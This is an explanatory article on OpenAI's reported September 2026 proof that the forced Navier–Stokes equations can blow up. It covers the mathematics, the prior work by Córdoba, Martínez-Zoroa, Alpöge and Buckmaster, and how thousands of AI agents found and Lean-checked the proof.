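# OpenAI's 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up

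## The Navier–Stokes equations and the prize question

On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard mathematical description of how water, air and other fluids move, can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the argument 88 hours after the first agents started. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI also published a formalization, a version of the proof that a computer can check. It was written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts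 a proof only if every step follows from stated definitions and axioms. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million in 2000. Three days after OpenAI published the proof, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled.

### The equations

The equations date from the nineteenth century and carry the names of Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study the flow of blood. They have two unknowns. One is the velocity u(x, t), an arrow giving the speed and direction of the fluid at each point x and time t. The other is the pressure p(x, t), a single number at each point and time. For a fluid of constant density the equations are

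∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

The first line is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid (with the density divided out). The left side is the parcel's acceleration and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. Term by term:

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is the transport of the flow by itself. Where a river narrows, the speed at each point may be perfectly steady, and yet every parcel of water accelerates as it enters the narrows, because it has moved to a place where the flow is faster. This term contains u twice, so doubling the velocity quadruples it. Most of the mathematical difficulty comes from here, as OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the proof paper itself, remarks.
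- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low.
- νΔu is internal friction. The symbol Δ compares the velocity at a point with the average velocity just around it, so a parcel that outruns its neighbours slows down and they speed up. The positive number ν is the viscosity, large for honey and small for water.
- f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. A problem with such a force is forced. In an unforced problem f is zero, and the fluid moves on its own after the start.

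The second line is the incompressibility condition, which requires that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it. A parcel squeezed in one direction must therefore stretch in another. At every instant, pressure takes whatever values keep the flow incompressible, rather than following its own law of motion, so a disturbance in one place alters the pressure everywhere at once.

Setting the viscosity ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which are older. Mathematicians usually study the two systems together. Viscosity evens out sharp differences in velocity, and the prize question is, roughly, whether it always does so fast enough to prevent blow-up.

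### Smooth solutions and blow-up

Mathematicians wanted a proof about the properties that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations must have. News reports often speak of "solving" the equations, which is misleading. Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that nobody was looking for a formula, and that computers have produced approximate solutions for decades.

The main such property is smoothness. A smooth function has derivatives of every order, with no jumps, corners or infinities. The official description of the problem, by Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, requires a smooth starting velocity that fades rapidly at large distances, along with all its derivatives. Any force must be smooth too and must fade in both space and time. A solution then counts as physically reasonable only if its velocity and pressure stay smooth for all later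 time and its kinetic energy stays below some fixed bound. Kinetic energy here means half the integral of the squared speed over the whole fluid. (The density is again left out.)

Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for at least a short time. The blow-up time is the longest time for which the solution stays smooth. If it is finite, the solution blows up, or forms a singularity, meaning that its velocity or the derivatives of its velocity become unbounded as that time approaches. Fefferman notes that for the Navier–Stokes equations, the velocity itself must become unbounded. Mathematicians had long known that sufficiently gentle starting flows stay smooth forever, and that in two dimensions all smooth starting flows do. In three dimensions, Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a solution in a weaker, generalized sense always exists for all time, but he did not prove that it stays smooth.

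A blow-up is a failure of the model, and no real fluid blows up. Caltech's *Pushing the boundaries of fluid equations* compares it to a driving simulation in which the car goes from 50 to 60 miles an hour and then instantly to infinity, a sign that something is wrong with the simulation. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, so nothing in them stops a whirl from shrinking indefinitely, whereas real fluids consist of molecules. The model could fail even before a whirl shrinks to the scale of molecules, because the equations also assume constant density, and fluids compress appreciably as their speed nears that of sound. Before anyone knew whether blow-up was possible, the mathematicians Kerr and Oliver concluded that if singularities form, the equations' account of small-scale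 flow "must be missing essential physics".

None of this affects how the equations are used in practice. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, assured readers that planes will not fall out of the sky and that weather forecasts are still meaningful. A blow-up is interesting mathematically because it shows how much can follow from Newton's law and a little friction.

### Why bounded energy does not prevent blow-up

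The obvious way to try to rule out a blow-up is through energy. Multiplying the first equation by u and integrating over all space gives an equation for the total energy. The transport and pressure terms drop out because they only move energy from place to place, and the viscous term can only remove it. The energy of an unforced flow therefore never rises, and a smooth force that fades in time can add only a finite amount. This limits the total energy, but it barely restricts how tightly the flow can concentrate.

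A symmetry of the equations makes this precise. If u(x, t) solves the unforced equations with pressure p(x, t), then for any positive number λ so does

λu(λx, λ²t), with pressure λ²p(λx, λ²t).

With λ = 10, the new flow is ten times faster and ten times smaller in every direction, and it evolves a hundred times as quickly. Its squared speed is 100 times larger, but it fills only a thousandth of the volume, so it carries a tenth of the energy. Small, violent flows therefore need little energy in three dimensions. In two dimensions the area shrinks by a factor of 100, which exactly offsets the larger squared speed, so the small copy has the same energy as the original. *Global Regularity of Axisymmetric Navier-Stokes Equations with NHL Boundary Conditions (2026)* uses the standard terms, calling the energy "critical" in two dimensions and "supercritical" in three, where it no longer controls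 the behaviour of the flow at small scales.

Viscous friction acts most strongly on fine detail, so the viscosity term grows as the scale shrinks, but the transport term grows just as fast. Under the change of scale with λ = 10, both terms become 1,000 times larger, so the balance between them does not change.

The energy bound doesn't forbid a flow from speeding up without limit. A flow might, for example, take one second to turn part of itself into a copy ten times smaller and ten times faster, which then does the same, and so on. The second step takes a hundredth of a second and the third a ten-thousandth, so infinitely many steps fit into less than 1.02 seconds. The speed grows without limit, while the energy in the active part falls tenfold at each step. A proof of blow-up has to show that some solution of the equations actually behaves like this. Natural candidates are self-similar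 flows, which keep the same shape while shrinking and speeding up by fixed powers of the time left before the blow-up.

A blow-up does not require a non-zero amount of energy to gather at a single point, an example Scientific American once gave of what a blow-up might involve. In the flow that OpenAI constructed, the energy of the shrinking core tends to zero while its speed becomes unbounded.

A bound on certain other quantities, such as the integral of the cubed speed, would have been enough to exclude blow-up. This integral does not change under the scaling. For λ = 10, the cubed speed rises by a factor of 1,000 and the volume falls by the same factor. Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák proved that an unforced solution stays smooth as long as this integral stays bounded. Tao (2019) later worked out explicit estimates for their theorem in *Quantitative bounds for critically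 bounded solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations*. But the equations supply a bound on the energy, and nobody could derive a bound on this integral from it. Grujić uses the term "scaling gap" for the distance between what the equations guarantee and what a proof of smoothness would need.

### The four alternatives

Fefferman did not pose a single yes-or-no question. To give "reasonable leeway to solvers", he asked for a proof of any one of four statements, all of them about three dimensions and positive viscosity:

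- Alternative A: in all of space, with no outside force, every admissible starting velocity leads to a solution that is smooth for all time and has bounded energy.
- Alternative B: the same holds in a periodic box, where the flow repeats itself in each direction, so that fluid leaving through one face re-enters through the opposite one. The solution must be smooth and periodic.
- Alternative C: in all of space, there are some admissible starting velocity and some smooth, rapidly fading force for which no solution is smooth for all time with bounded energy.
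- Alternative D: the same breakdown occurs in a periodic box, with a smooth periodic force that fades in time.

"Admissible" means that the starting velocity meets Fefferman's conditions. It must be smooth and incompressible, and it must either fade rapidly with distance (in all of space) or repeat periodically (in the box). None of the four versions has walls. Without a boundary, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff", Fefferman says in Quanta Magazine, whereas with one, the singularity may come from the fluid's interaction with the boundary.

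It is logically possible for A and C both to be true, so they are not exact opposites. A is the claim that, with no force, no start leads to a breakdown. Its exact opposite is that some start does. C also permits a force, which makes it easier to prove. Since a force of zero counts as smooth, any unforced breakdown in all of space would also be an example for C. But a breakdown that depends on a force would not show whether a fluid can break down without one.

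| What someone proves, in all of space | Alternative A | Alternative C |
|---|---|---|
| Some forced flow blows up | Open | True |
| Some unforced flow with an admissible start blows up | False | True |
| Every unforced flow with an admissible start stays smooth | True | Open |

B and D are related in the same way in the periodic box. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* allow a resolution in either direction.

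C lets one choose the force, but Fefferman's conditions require that force to remain smooth at the blow-up time and afterwards. Without this requirement, one could write down any incompressible flow that blows up, put it into the equations, and use what is left over, the residual, as the force. For example, a fixed swirl v(x) that speeds up as v(x)/(1 − t) becomes infinite at time 1, but the force it needs grows like 1/(1 − t)² and becomes infinite too. For the force to stay smooth, the separate terms of the equations have to become infinite and cancel one another so exactly that what remains is smooth.

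C also contains the words "no solution", so a proof must rule out any other flow that has the same start and the same force as the exploding one but stays smooth forever. Uniqueness rules this out, because two smooth solutions with bounded energy, the same start and the same force must agree for as long as both last. A solution that stayed smooth forever would therefore have to match the exploding one up to the blow-up time, and it could not then be smooth there.

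OpenAI proved C in this form for every positive viscosity, starting with a fluid at rest. The same construction gives D, because the flow and its force vanish outside a bounded region and so fit inside a periodic box. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls (2026)* describes A and B as "untouched".

The result closed off one way of proving A and B. Tao (2013), in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier–Stokes global regularity problem*, had shown that both would follow if the forced periodic problem always had well-behaved solutions, in a suitable technical sense. D means that this premise is false, but either A or B could still have held for reasons special to unforced flow.

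By then few specialists seem to have expected them to hold. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that blow-up with a force was widely expected to be possible, and that it should be possible even without one. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, had proved blow-up for the unforced equations in three dimensions, with a Lean formalization. Such a proof refutes A if the starting flow is admissible and fills all of space.

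## Attempts to prove blow-up, 1934 to August 2026

For most of the twentieth century, mathematicians could neither construct a blow-up nor rule one out. They could only prove restrictions on a singularity, such as how small it would have to be or which quantities would have to become infinite along with the speed. Constructions came much later, and the line of work that led to the 2026 proofs began only around 2021, with two mathematicians in Madrid who were using a method that few others used.

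### Restrictions on any blow-up

Leray's weak solutions of 1934 satisfy the equations only in an averaged sense. The two sides must agree after multiplication by any smooth test function and integration over space and time, but they need not agree at every point. This condition makes sense even for a velocity that has no derivatives. The solutions also obey an energy inequality, so the kinetic energy at any moment plus the energy removed by friction never exceeds the starting energy plus the energy supplied by the force. As long as a smooth solution exists, Leray's solution coincides with it. If smoothness fails, Leray's solution continues, but his construction does not show that the continuation is unique.

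In 1982 Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg limited the size of the set where smoothness can fail. They proved that, for a suitable weak solution, the points of space and time near which the velocity is unbounded have "one-dimensional parabolic measure" zero (Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations with a force*, 2024). "Parabolic" means that a time r² counts as much as a distance r, which matches the scaling of the equations. A piece of a curve in space has positive measure in this sense, and so does any interval of time at a fixed point. A singularity therefore cannot fill a piece of a curve, even for an instant, or stay at one point for any length of time. The theorem does not rule out singularities at isolated points in space and time.

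Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák proved that an unforced flow stays smooth as long as the integral of its cubed speed stays bounded. If a flow shrank towards a point as an exact copy of itself, this integral would not change, so a flow that started with a finite integral could not blow up this way. An unforced singularity must therefore either change shape as it shrinks or fade so slowly with distance that the integral is infinite from the start.

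Others asked how much friction would guarantee smoothness. Ordinary viscosity damps a ripple of frequency M (the number of oscillations per unit length, up to a constant) at a rate proportional to M². To vary the friction, they replaced the exponent 2 with a number α, called the order of the friction. Jacques-Louis Lions proved that solutions stay smooth forever when α is at least 5/2, and later results allowed friction only very slightly weaker than that. The true equations have α = 2, where energy bounds are too weak to prove smoothness.

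A separate group of results concerns uniqueness. Tristan Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol proved, in *Nonuniqueness of weak solutions to the Navier-Stokes equation* (2017), that weak solutions with finite energy need not be unique. Their solutions are weaker than Leray's, because they need not obey the energy inequality. For Leray's solutions, Hao Jia and Šverák had proved non-uniqueness only under a condition, and Julien Guillod and Šverák had numerical evidence that the condition holds. In 2021 Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo settled the forced case by constructing two different Leray solutions that start from rest under the same force, which is too rough for the prize problem. Thomas Hou of Caltech, in the abstract of a talk at the University of Cambridge, describes later work with Yixuan Wang and Changhe Yang that needs no force. *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness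 of smooth solutions* (2025) presents flows in which energy arrives from infinitely fine scales and moves to coarse ones. These solutions are singular at the moment they branch off, so they do not contradict the uniqueness that Alternative C relies on.

These results make Leray's solutions less useful as a fallback, because a theory that allows several solutions for the same starting flow cannot predict what happens after smoothness fails. They do not show blow-up from a smooth start.

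### Tao's averaged equation

Specialists had long suspected that energy bounds alone could never prove smoothness. Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, turned the suspicion into a theorem. With the pressure eliminated and the viscosity set to 1, the unforced equations become

∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u),

where B contains the transport and pressure terms, which leave the total energy unchanged. Tao replaced B by an averaged version. To form it, one rotates, rescales and filters the flows that go into B, does the same to what comes out, and averages over many such choices. The averaged term obeys the same energy law and essentially all the same upper bounds on its size. Yet the new equation has a smooth starting flow that blows up in finite time.

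Any argument that uses only the energy law and those upper bounds would also apply to the averaged equation, where its conclusion is false, so no such argument can prove Alternative A. The theorem does not rule out methods that use B's finer structure. Tao gives the work of Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák as an example, since it needs pointwise control of the nonlinear term, which averaging destroys.

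The way Tao's flow blows up also mattered later. Its energy can be pictured as sitting at a series of scales, each a fixed factor smaller than the last. In a simpler model by Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović, energy moves down the series, but some of it leaks on to the next scale before the previous transfer is complete, so the energy spreads over many scales and friction removes it. Tao gave each scale four components instead of one and arranged their interactions like the parts of a circuit. Some interactions pump energy from one component to another, some amplify it, and some rotate it between two components. The circuit holds energy at one scale for a while, then abruptly passes nearly all of it to the next. At size r, a transfer takes a time of about r^(5/2), while friction takes about r². At r = 1/100 the transfer is ten times faster than friction, and this ratio grows as r shrinks.

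As Tao said, the averaged equation is artificial, because the averaging keeps the interactions that the circuit needs and suppresses those that would disrupt it. But the paper sketched a programme for building a similar machine out of real fluid. In a blog post with the paper's title, Tao (2014) wrote that he was "increasingly inclined to believe" that the true equations blow up, though only for a very small set of starting flows. This view was still uncommon. Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that ten years earlier "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes".

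### Computing a blow-up and then proving it

Many more people believed in a singularity for the Euler equations. The usual way to look for one is to guess that it is self-similar, so that an observer who zooms in at the right rate sees a flow that does not change. In the zoomed coordinates the blow-up time lies infinitely far in the future, and finding a blow-up becomes a matter of finding a steady shape, called the profile. The method then has three steps:

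1. Compute an approximate profile numerically, with as small a residual as possible.
2. Prove that small deviations from the profile die away in the zoomed coordinates.
3. Check that the damping is strong enough to absorb the residual. A true solution that starts near the profile then stays near it for all zoomed time, which in ordinary time means right up to the blow-up.

The checks use interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a guaranteed lower and upper bound for every number, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

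Guo Luo and Hou found the leading candidate for blow-up by simulation. In a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, the flow appears to form a singularity at the wall. Their study, first published in 2014 and reissued as *Formation of Finite-Time Singularities in the 3D Axisymmetric Euler Equations* (2019), tested the data against the main known criteria for blow-up and found a self-similar structure near the singular point. This was strong numerical evidence. Chen and Hou proved the blow-up in 2022, for smooth starting flows with finite energy, in *Stable nearly self-similar blowup of the 2D Boussinesq and 3D Euler equations*. The hard step was showing that small deviations from the nearly self-similar flow are damped. They split the evolution of these deviations into a main part, which they could estimate sharply, and a correction involving only finitely many directions,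 which a computer could bound.

Tarek Elgindi had already proved blow-up for the Euler equations in all of space, with no wall, but his starting velocity was not smooth. It belonged to the class C^(1,α), with α very small, which means that its first derivatives exist and change by at most a constant times r^α over a distance r. This requirement is weak when α is small. If α = 0.1 and the constant is 1, a derivative can still change by 0.1 over a distance of 10^(-10).

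Elgindi's flows are symmetric about an axis and do not rotate around it. Such flows stay regular forever once α exceeds 1/3, so raising α cannot produce a smooth flow that blows up. Preprints by Chen and Shkoller, cited in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation*, prove blow-up for every α below 1/3. A smooth example of blow-up needs rotation or less symmetry.

Researchers also began searching numerically with physics-informed neural networks, in which the network represents the unknown flow and training adjusts it to make the residual small. In an early use of the method, Buckmaster computed approximate profiles in 2022 with Yongji Wang, Ching-Yao Lai and Javier Gómez-Serrano. In September 2025, *Discovering new solutions to century-old problems in fluid dynamics* (Wang and Blackwell, 2025) announced a collaboration with Google DeepMind on unstable singularities. A stable singularity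 still forms after a small change to the starting flow, but an unstable one needs an exactly tuned start. Almost any error pushes the flow away from it, so ordinary simulation tends to miss it. The group's paper, *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), gives high-precision candidates for several simpler fluid equations. These were of interest mainly for what they might lead to, because many researchers expected any blow-up without walls to be unstable.

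On 7 September 2026 Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar released the last candidate of this kind before OpenAI's announcement, a profile for the Euler equations in all of space, without walls or force. This one, by contrast, appears to be stable. Anandkumar (2026), in *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing*, explains that earlier networks tended to collapse to a trivial solution, so the group added constraints to steer the training away from it. They then refitted the result with splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials, to get error bounds tight enough for a proof. They had evidence but had not completed step 2. Tao (2026) called the profile promising but noted that a rigorous proof of stability "may still require enormous computational and theoretical effort".

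For the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, the numerical route had produced a possible candidate, from Hou, and no proof.

### The layer method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, started from a different idea and used no computer. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa built the flow out of infinitely many layers, each much finer than the one before, instead of looking for one shape that shrinks. They used an outside force to cancel the errors.

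Tao describes the method in a form that fits any equation of motion. Put every term except the force on the left and write the equation as

N(u) = f.

For Navier–Stokes, N(u) is ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu. The aim is a flow u that blows up while its residual f stays smooth. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with a flow u_lo that varies only over long distances (low frequency). Its force f_lo = N(u_lo) is smooth.
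2. Add a small correction u_hi, a fine ripple close to one point. Choose it so that the existing flow amplifies it strongly shortly before the blow-up time.
3. Work out the extra force, f_hi = N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo). Choose the ripple so that this is almost zero, which means that the ripple moves almost as it would with no outside help.
4. Treat u_lo + u_hi as the new starting flow and repeat, with a ripple that is finer, starts later and grows faster.
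5. Pass to the limit. The velocity is now a sum of infinitely many ripples, and the force is a sum of infinitely many tiny corrections.

The ripple can be steep even when its height is small. A wave of height a and frequency M has a slope of about aM, so a height of one thousandth and a frequency of one million give a slope of about 1,000. The heights of successive ripples can have a finite sum while their slopes grow without bound, and for the Euler equations unbounded slopes are enough for a blow-up.

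In *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations*, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (2023) attribute the amplification to the stretching of vorticity, the local spin of the fluid. Near the chosen point, the coarse flow looks like a saddle, with velocity (x₁, −x₂, 0), so fluid streams out along the first axis and in along the second. Vorticity grows when the flow stretches it lengthwise, as a skater spins faster with arms pulled in. A small patch of vorticity pointing along the first axis therefore grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the saddle's strength. Once the patch is strong, it produces its own saddle, much smaller and much more intense, along a different pair of axes, and this saddle stretches the next patch. The stages shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

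Almost all influence between layers runs from coarse to fine, because the velocity of a fine layer largely cancels at a distance. The main danger is a layer's effect on itself, which could be large because the layer is both intense and tightly packed. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa chose wave shapes for which most of this effect cancels, and let the force absorb the rest.

### How rough the forces were

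Keeping the total force small is fairly easy, but keeping it smooth is much harder. Differentiating a ripple of frequency M multiplies its height by M. If the extra force at each stage has height M^(−2.5), its second derivative has height M^(−0.5), and the sum over all stages is finite. Its third derivative has height M^(0.5), and the sum diverges. For the total to be smooth, the extra force must eventually be smaller than every fixed power of 1/M, so the accuracy of the approximation, measured as a power of 1/M, has to improve without limit from one stage to the next.

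The 2023 construction for the Euler equations fell well short of this, because its force has only one derivative in space. That derivative is Hölder continuous, as in Elgindi's result, with exponent just under 1/2.

A result for the porous-medium equation came much closer. This equation describes fluid seeping through a material like sand, where the fluid's density at each instant determines its velocity (Darcy's law). If heavy fluid lies above light fluid, a ripple in the density grows exponentially, which supplies the amplification. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa proved blow-up for this equation in *Finite time singularities of smooth solutions for the 2D incompressible porous media* (2024). Their force is smooth in space, but they showed only that it stays bounded in time. They remarked that smoothness in time should follow with more work.

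They obtained a force with derivatives of every order in space by repeatedly correcting their errors. After adding a ripple, they split the leftover force into a "good" part, smooth and small enough to keep, and a "bad" part that is too large. The bad part still has the form of a ripple, so they could build a second correction from it to cancel it. This leaves a smaller bad part, which they treated in the same way. Finer layers get more rounds of correction, and the number of rounds tends to infinity as the layers get finer.

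This did not carry over immediately to other equations. Córdoba, Andrés Laín-Sanclemente and Martínez-Zoroa (2025) treated the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid that moves because warm parts rise and cold parts sink. In May 2026, their *Vorticity blow-up for the 2D incompressible non-homogeneous Euler equations* extended that argument to a frictionless fluid of varying density. In both cases the force was rougher than in the original Euler result.

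| Equations | Year | Smoothness of the force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, three dimensions | 2023 | One derivative in space, with exponent just under 0.5 |
| Porous medium, two dimensions | 2024 | Every derivative in space, but only bounded in time |
| Navier–Stokes with much weaker friction, three dimensions | 2024 | One derivative in space, with a small exponent; integrable in time |
| Boussinesq, two dimensions | 2025 | One derivative in space, with exponent just under 0.155 |
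| Euler with varying density, two dimensions | 2026 | One derivative in space, with exponent just under 0.155 |

Only the force in the porous-medium equation came close to meeting Fefferman's standard for Alternative C, and of the five equations, that one least resembles Navier–Stokes.

### Alpöge and Buckmaster reach smooth forces

Buckmaster, at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, took up the Madrid programme as a private collaboration, making heavy use of large language models. Late on 7 September 2026 they released proofs that the porous-medium, Boussinesq and three-dimensional Euler equations can blow up under forces that are smooth in both space and time. They wrote in *Blowup for the Boussinesq equations with smooth forcing* that "the primary intellectual credit for the underlying strategy" belongs to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

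The porous-medium paper has a third author, Matei Coiculescu, and stays closest to the original. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM blow-up to uniformly space-time smooth forcing*, work in a periodic box and filter out the finest detail of each flow before adding the next ripple, so that the estimates do not lose derivatives from stage to stage. A number β sets the trade-off. At a stage with exponent β, the authors control about 1/(4β) − 10 derivatives of the added force, counting those in time as well as space, and need about 1/β² rounds of correction. For β = 1/80 that means 10 derivatives and 6,400 rounds. For β = 1/160 it means 30 derivatives and 25,600 rounds. The construction keeps β fixed until the frequencies are high enough to afford the next halving, then halves it. Since β tends to zero, every derivative comes under control at some stage.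 (A paper that followed in October, *Finite-time blowup for 2D unforced IPM* (2026), adapts the method to do without a force.)

For the Boussinesq equations, the flow starts at rest with colder, heavier fluid on top. Each added wave has a velocity at right angles to the direction in which its temperature varies, so the wave does not carry itself along and its self-interaction cancels exactly. Buoyancy then makes it grow. A wave of frequency λ reaches a tiny temperature height of λ^(−7/8) but a large temperature slope of about λ^(1/8). Each frequency is at least the 202nd power of the one before.

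A growing wave also produces vorticity, and the resulting shear would interfere with the growth of the next wave. Alpöge and Buckmaster avoid this by slowly rotating the whole arrangement relative to gravity, which for a short time makes buoyancy remove the vorticity it had created. They stop when the newest wave's vorticity is exactly zero and its temperature slope is still large, and hold it there while the next wave grows. The temperature stays bounded throughout, but its slope tends to infinity and the vorticity becomes unbounded.

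The Euler result is for flows that are symmetric about an axis and rotate around it. The equations for these flows are closely related to the Boussinesq equations. As in the Boussinesq result, the force is zero outside a fixed region and stays smooth up to and including the blow-up time.

Buckmaster described a year of mostly slow progress, Quanta Magazine reports. For the porous-medium paper, the authors had Anthropic's Claude pick out the key elements of the Madrid proof and reproduce it. They then used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to write the main body, with the models doing much of the work of tracking constants and orders of correction. Progress then sped up, and on 15 August they obtained their first Boussinesq blow-up by feeding ideas from that work and other papers into Claude and trying one form of solution after another. The Euler result came at the same time, and the Lean check succeeded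 on 22 August.

At that point they had verified proofs that hardly anyone could read. Alpöge and Buckmaster called the first Boussinesq draft "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics", and said the drafts for Euler and for a weakened form of Navier–Stokes were soon even worse. They spent the following weeks rewriting, with Claude and with Codex running first GPT-5.6 Sol and then Astra. The published Boussinesq proof is later and simpler than the one from 15 August. They did not get as far with the Euler paper, which Buckmaster said "can only be described as AI slop" and apologised for. They had brought the release forward after word of their progress reached OpenAI, and the porous-medium paper also shows the haste. It has unfilled placeholders where it should identify the two Lean proofs by their digital fingerprints.

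The theorem can be correct even though the drafts explain it badly, because the case for its correctness rests on the Lean check. But other mathematicians could not yet get a clear idea from the drafts of why the argument works or how far it could be extended.

### What still separated this from Navier–Stokes

The remaining obstacle was viscosity. Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng had tried the layer method with viscosity in 2024, but it worked only when the viscosity was of order below about 0.093, and in the Navier–Stokes equations the order is 2.

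Their estimates show why the gap is so wide. A layer of frequency M grows only if the previous layer stretches it faster than friction damps it, so the previous layer's velocity gradient must exceed roughly M^α. If a layer of frequency 1,000 is followed by one of frequency 1,000,000, then with α = 0.05 the gradient needs to be about 2, which at frequency 1,000 takes a speed of only 0.002. With α = 2, which corresponds to real viscosity, the gradient needs to be 10¹² and the speed a billion. In the Madrid Euler flow only the velocity gradient blows up, while the velocity stays bounded, but under real viscosity the velocity must blow up too, as Fefferman remarked about Navier–Stokes singularities.

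This makes everything else harder. Córdoba and colleagues found that the spacing of frequencies that had worked for Euler fails with friction of any order, and that the spacings which do allow growth make the layers disturb one another more. A layer's effect on itself grows with the square of its strength, and so does the error that the force must absorb. The approximations also have to include friction while keeping the simple wave shapes that all the cancellations depend on. Alternative C still requires the force to be smooth.

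Alpöge and Buckmaster believed they had a proof for weakened friction, but the Lean check was not finished and they did not release the proof. They claimed no result for the full equations. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao by telephone, and Tao judged that their variant of the method had "a high likelihood of also extending to Navier-Stokes".

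## How OpenAI's agents found the proof, 1 to 6 September 2026

OpenAI had had a proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations for two days when Alpöge and Buckmaster released their papers late on 7 September. Most of the public information about the search comes from the announcement OpenAI published on 8 September. Some further detail comes from OpenAI staff's answers to reporters and from Buckmaster's written account of what two staff members told him on 6 September. Anyone can recheck the Lean proof on a computer, but outsiders cannot rerun the search because OpenAI has not released the model.

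### From the launch to the Euler result

OpenAI had been training the internal model since 28 August, and described its performance on the company's benchmarks, including mathematical ones, as unprecedented. On Tuesday 1 September the researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They launched agents on all six that were still open and on "a few other high-impact problems". Some coverage wrongly gives 28 August as the date the agents started, which is when the training began. Four days is very little time to train a large model from scratch, so OpenAI was probably training an existing model further, though it has not said so.

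The agents worked in groups of different sizes, and the members of a group could send one another messages. Each agent could also run code and read a cached copy of the internet, meaning stored pages in place of live websites. With code, an agent can test a proposed flow numerically before it spends effort on a proof. The stored pages presumably included published mathematics, such as the Madrid papers on the layer method, but OpenAI has not said how recent the copy was or what the agents read in it. Alpöge and Buckmaster's papers cannot have been there, since the search ended two days before they came out. (Whether traces of their work could have reached the model through training is a separate question, and part of the dispute over credit.)

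For each problem, OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the statement. Some of the Navier–Stokes groups got Alternatives A and B (smoothness), and others got C and D (breakdown). OpenAI had enough agents to try both sides, whereas a mathematician working alone has to guess which one to try and can lose years if the guess is wrong.

The agents also received some problems that OpenAI considered easier, including whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents settled this question in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers. The figure of "nearly 100" comes from OpenAI's own text, which Quanta Magazine quotes, though some coverage gives 1,000. Given the launch date and what came next, the agents must have finished between 3 and 5 September.

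### The move to Navier–Stokes

After the Euler result, OpenAI's researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the Millennium problems. They reassigned agents from the other problems to it and included the Euler proof in these agents' instructions. The two systems are similar enough to make that proof a natural starting point, but it is hard to tell how much it helped. Unlike the Euler flow, the flow in the Navier–Stokes proof that the agents eventually found needs a force.

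OpenAI has not said when it made the switch. The concentrated work on Navier–Stokes can have lasted at most about 38 of the 88 hours, because the Euler agents took about 50 hours and cannot have started before the first agents did.

At first the researchers encouraged the groups to explore a variety of approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. Waiting before pooling makes some sense, because groups that share everything from the start may all settle on the first idea that looks good. Sharing later still lets each group use estimates that others have proved. The group that found the proof had received guidance of this kind, but OpenAI has not said what it contained or which groups it came from. Groups working on A and B may have contributed, even though they were arguing for smoothness.

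Partway through the run, a further trained version of the model became available, and OpenAI switched the agents to it. Within four days, the researchers had changed the number of agents on Navier–Stokes, the material they started from, the insights they shared and the model. OpenAI describes no comparison run in which only one of these changed, so nobody outside the company can say which mattered most. Perhaps a few hundred agents with the newer model and the same hints would have been enough, since the Euler proof took fewer than 100 agents.

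The agents reached their proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model that OpenAI's customers could already use, took another 17 hours to write the Lean version and get it through the checker. Alpöge and Buckmaster had taken a week to get from their first Boussinesq and Euler proofs to a successful Lean check. OpenAI says the whole project was complete on 6 September.

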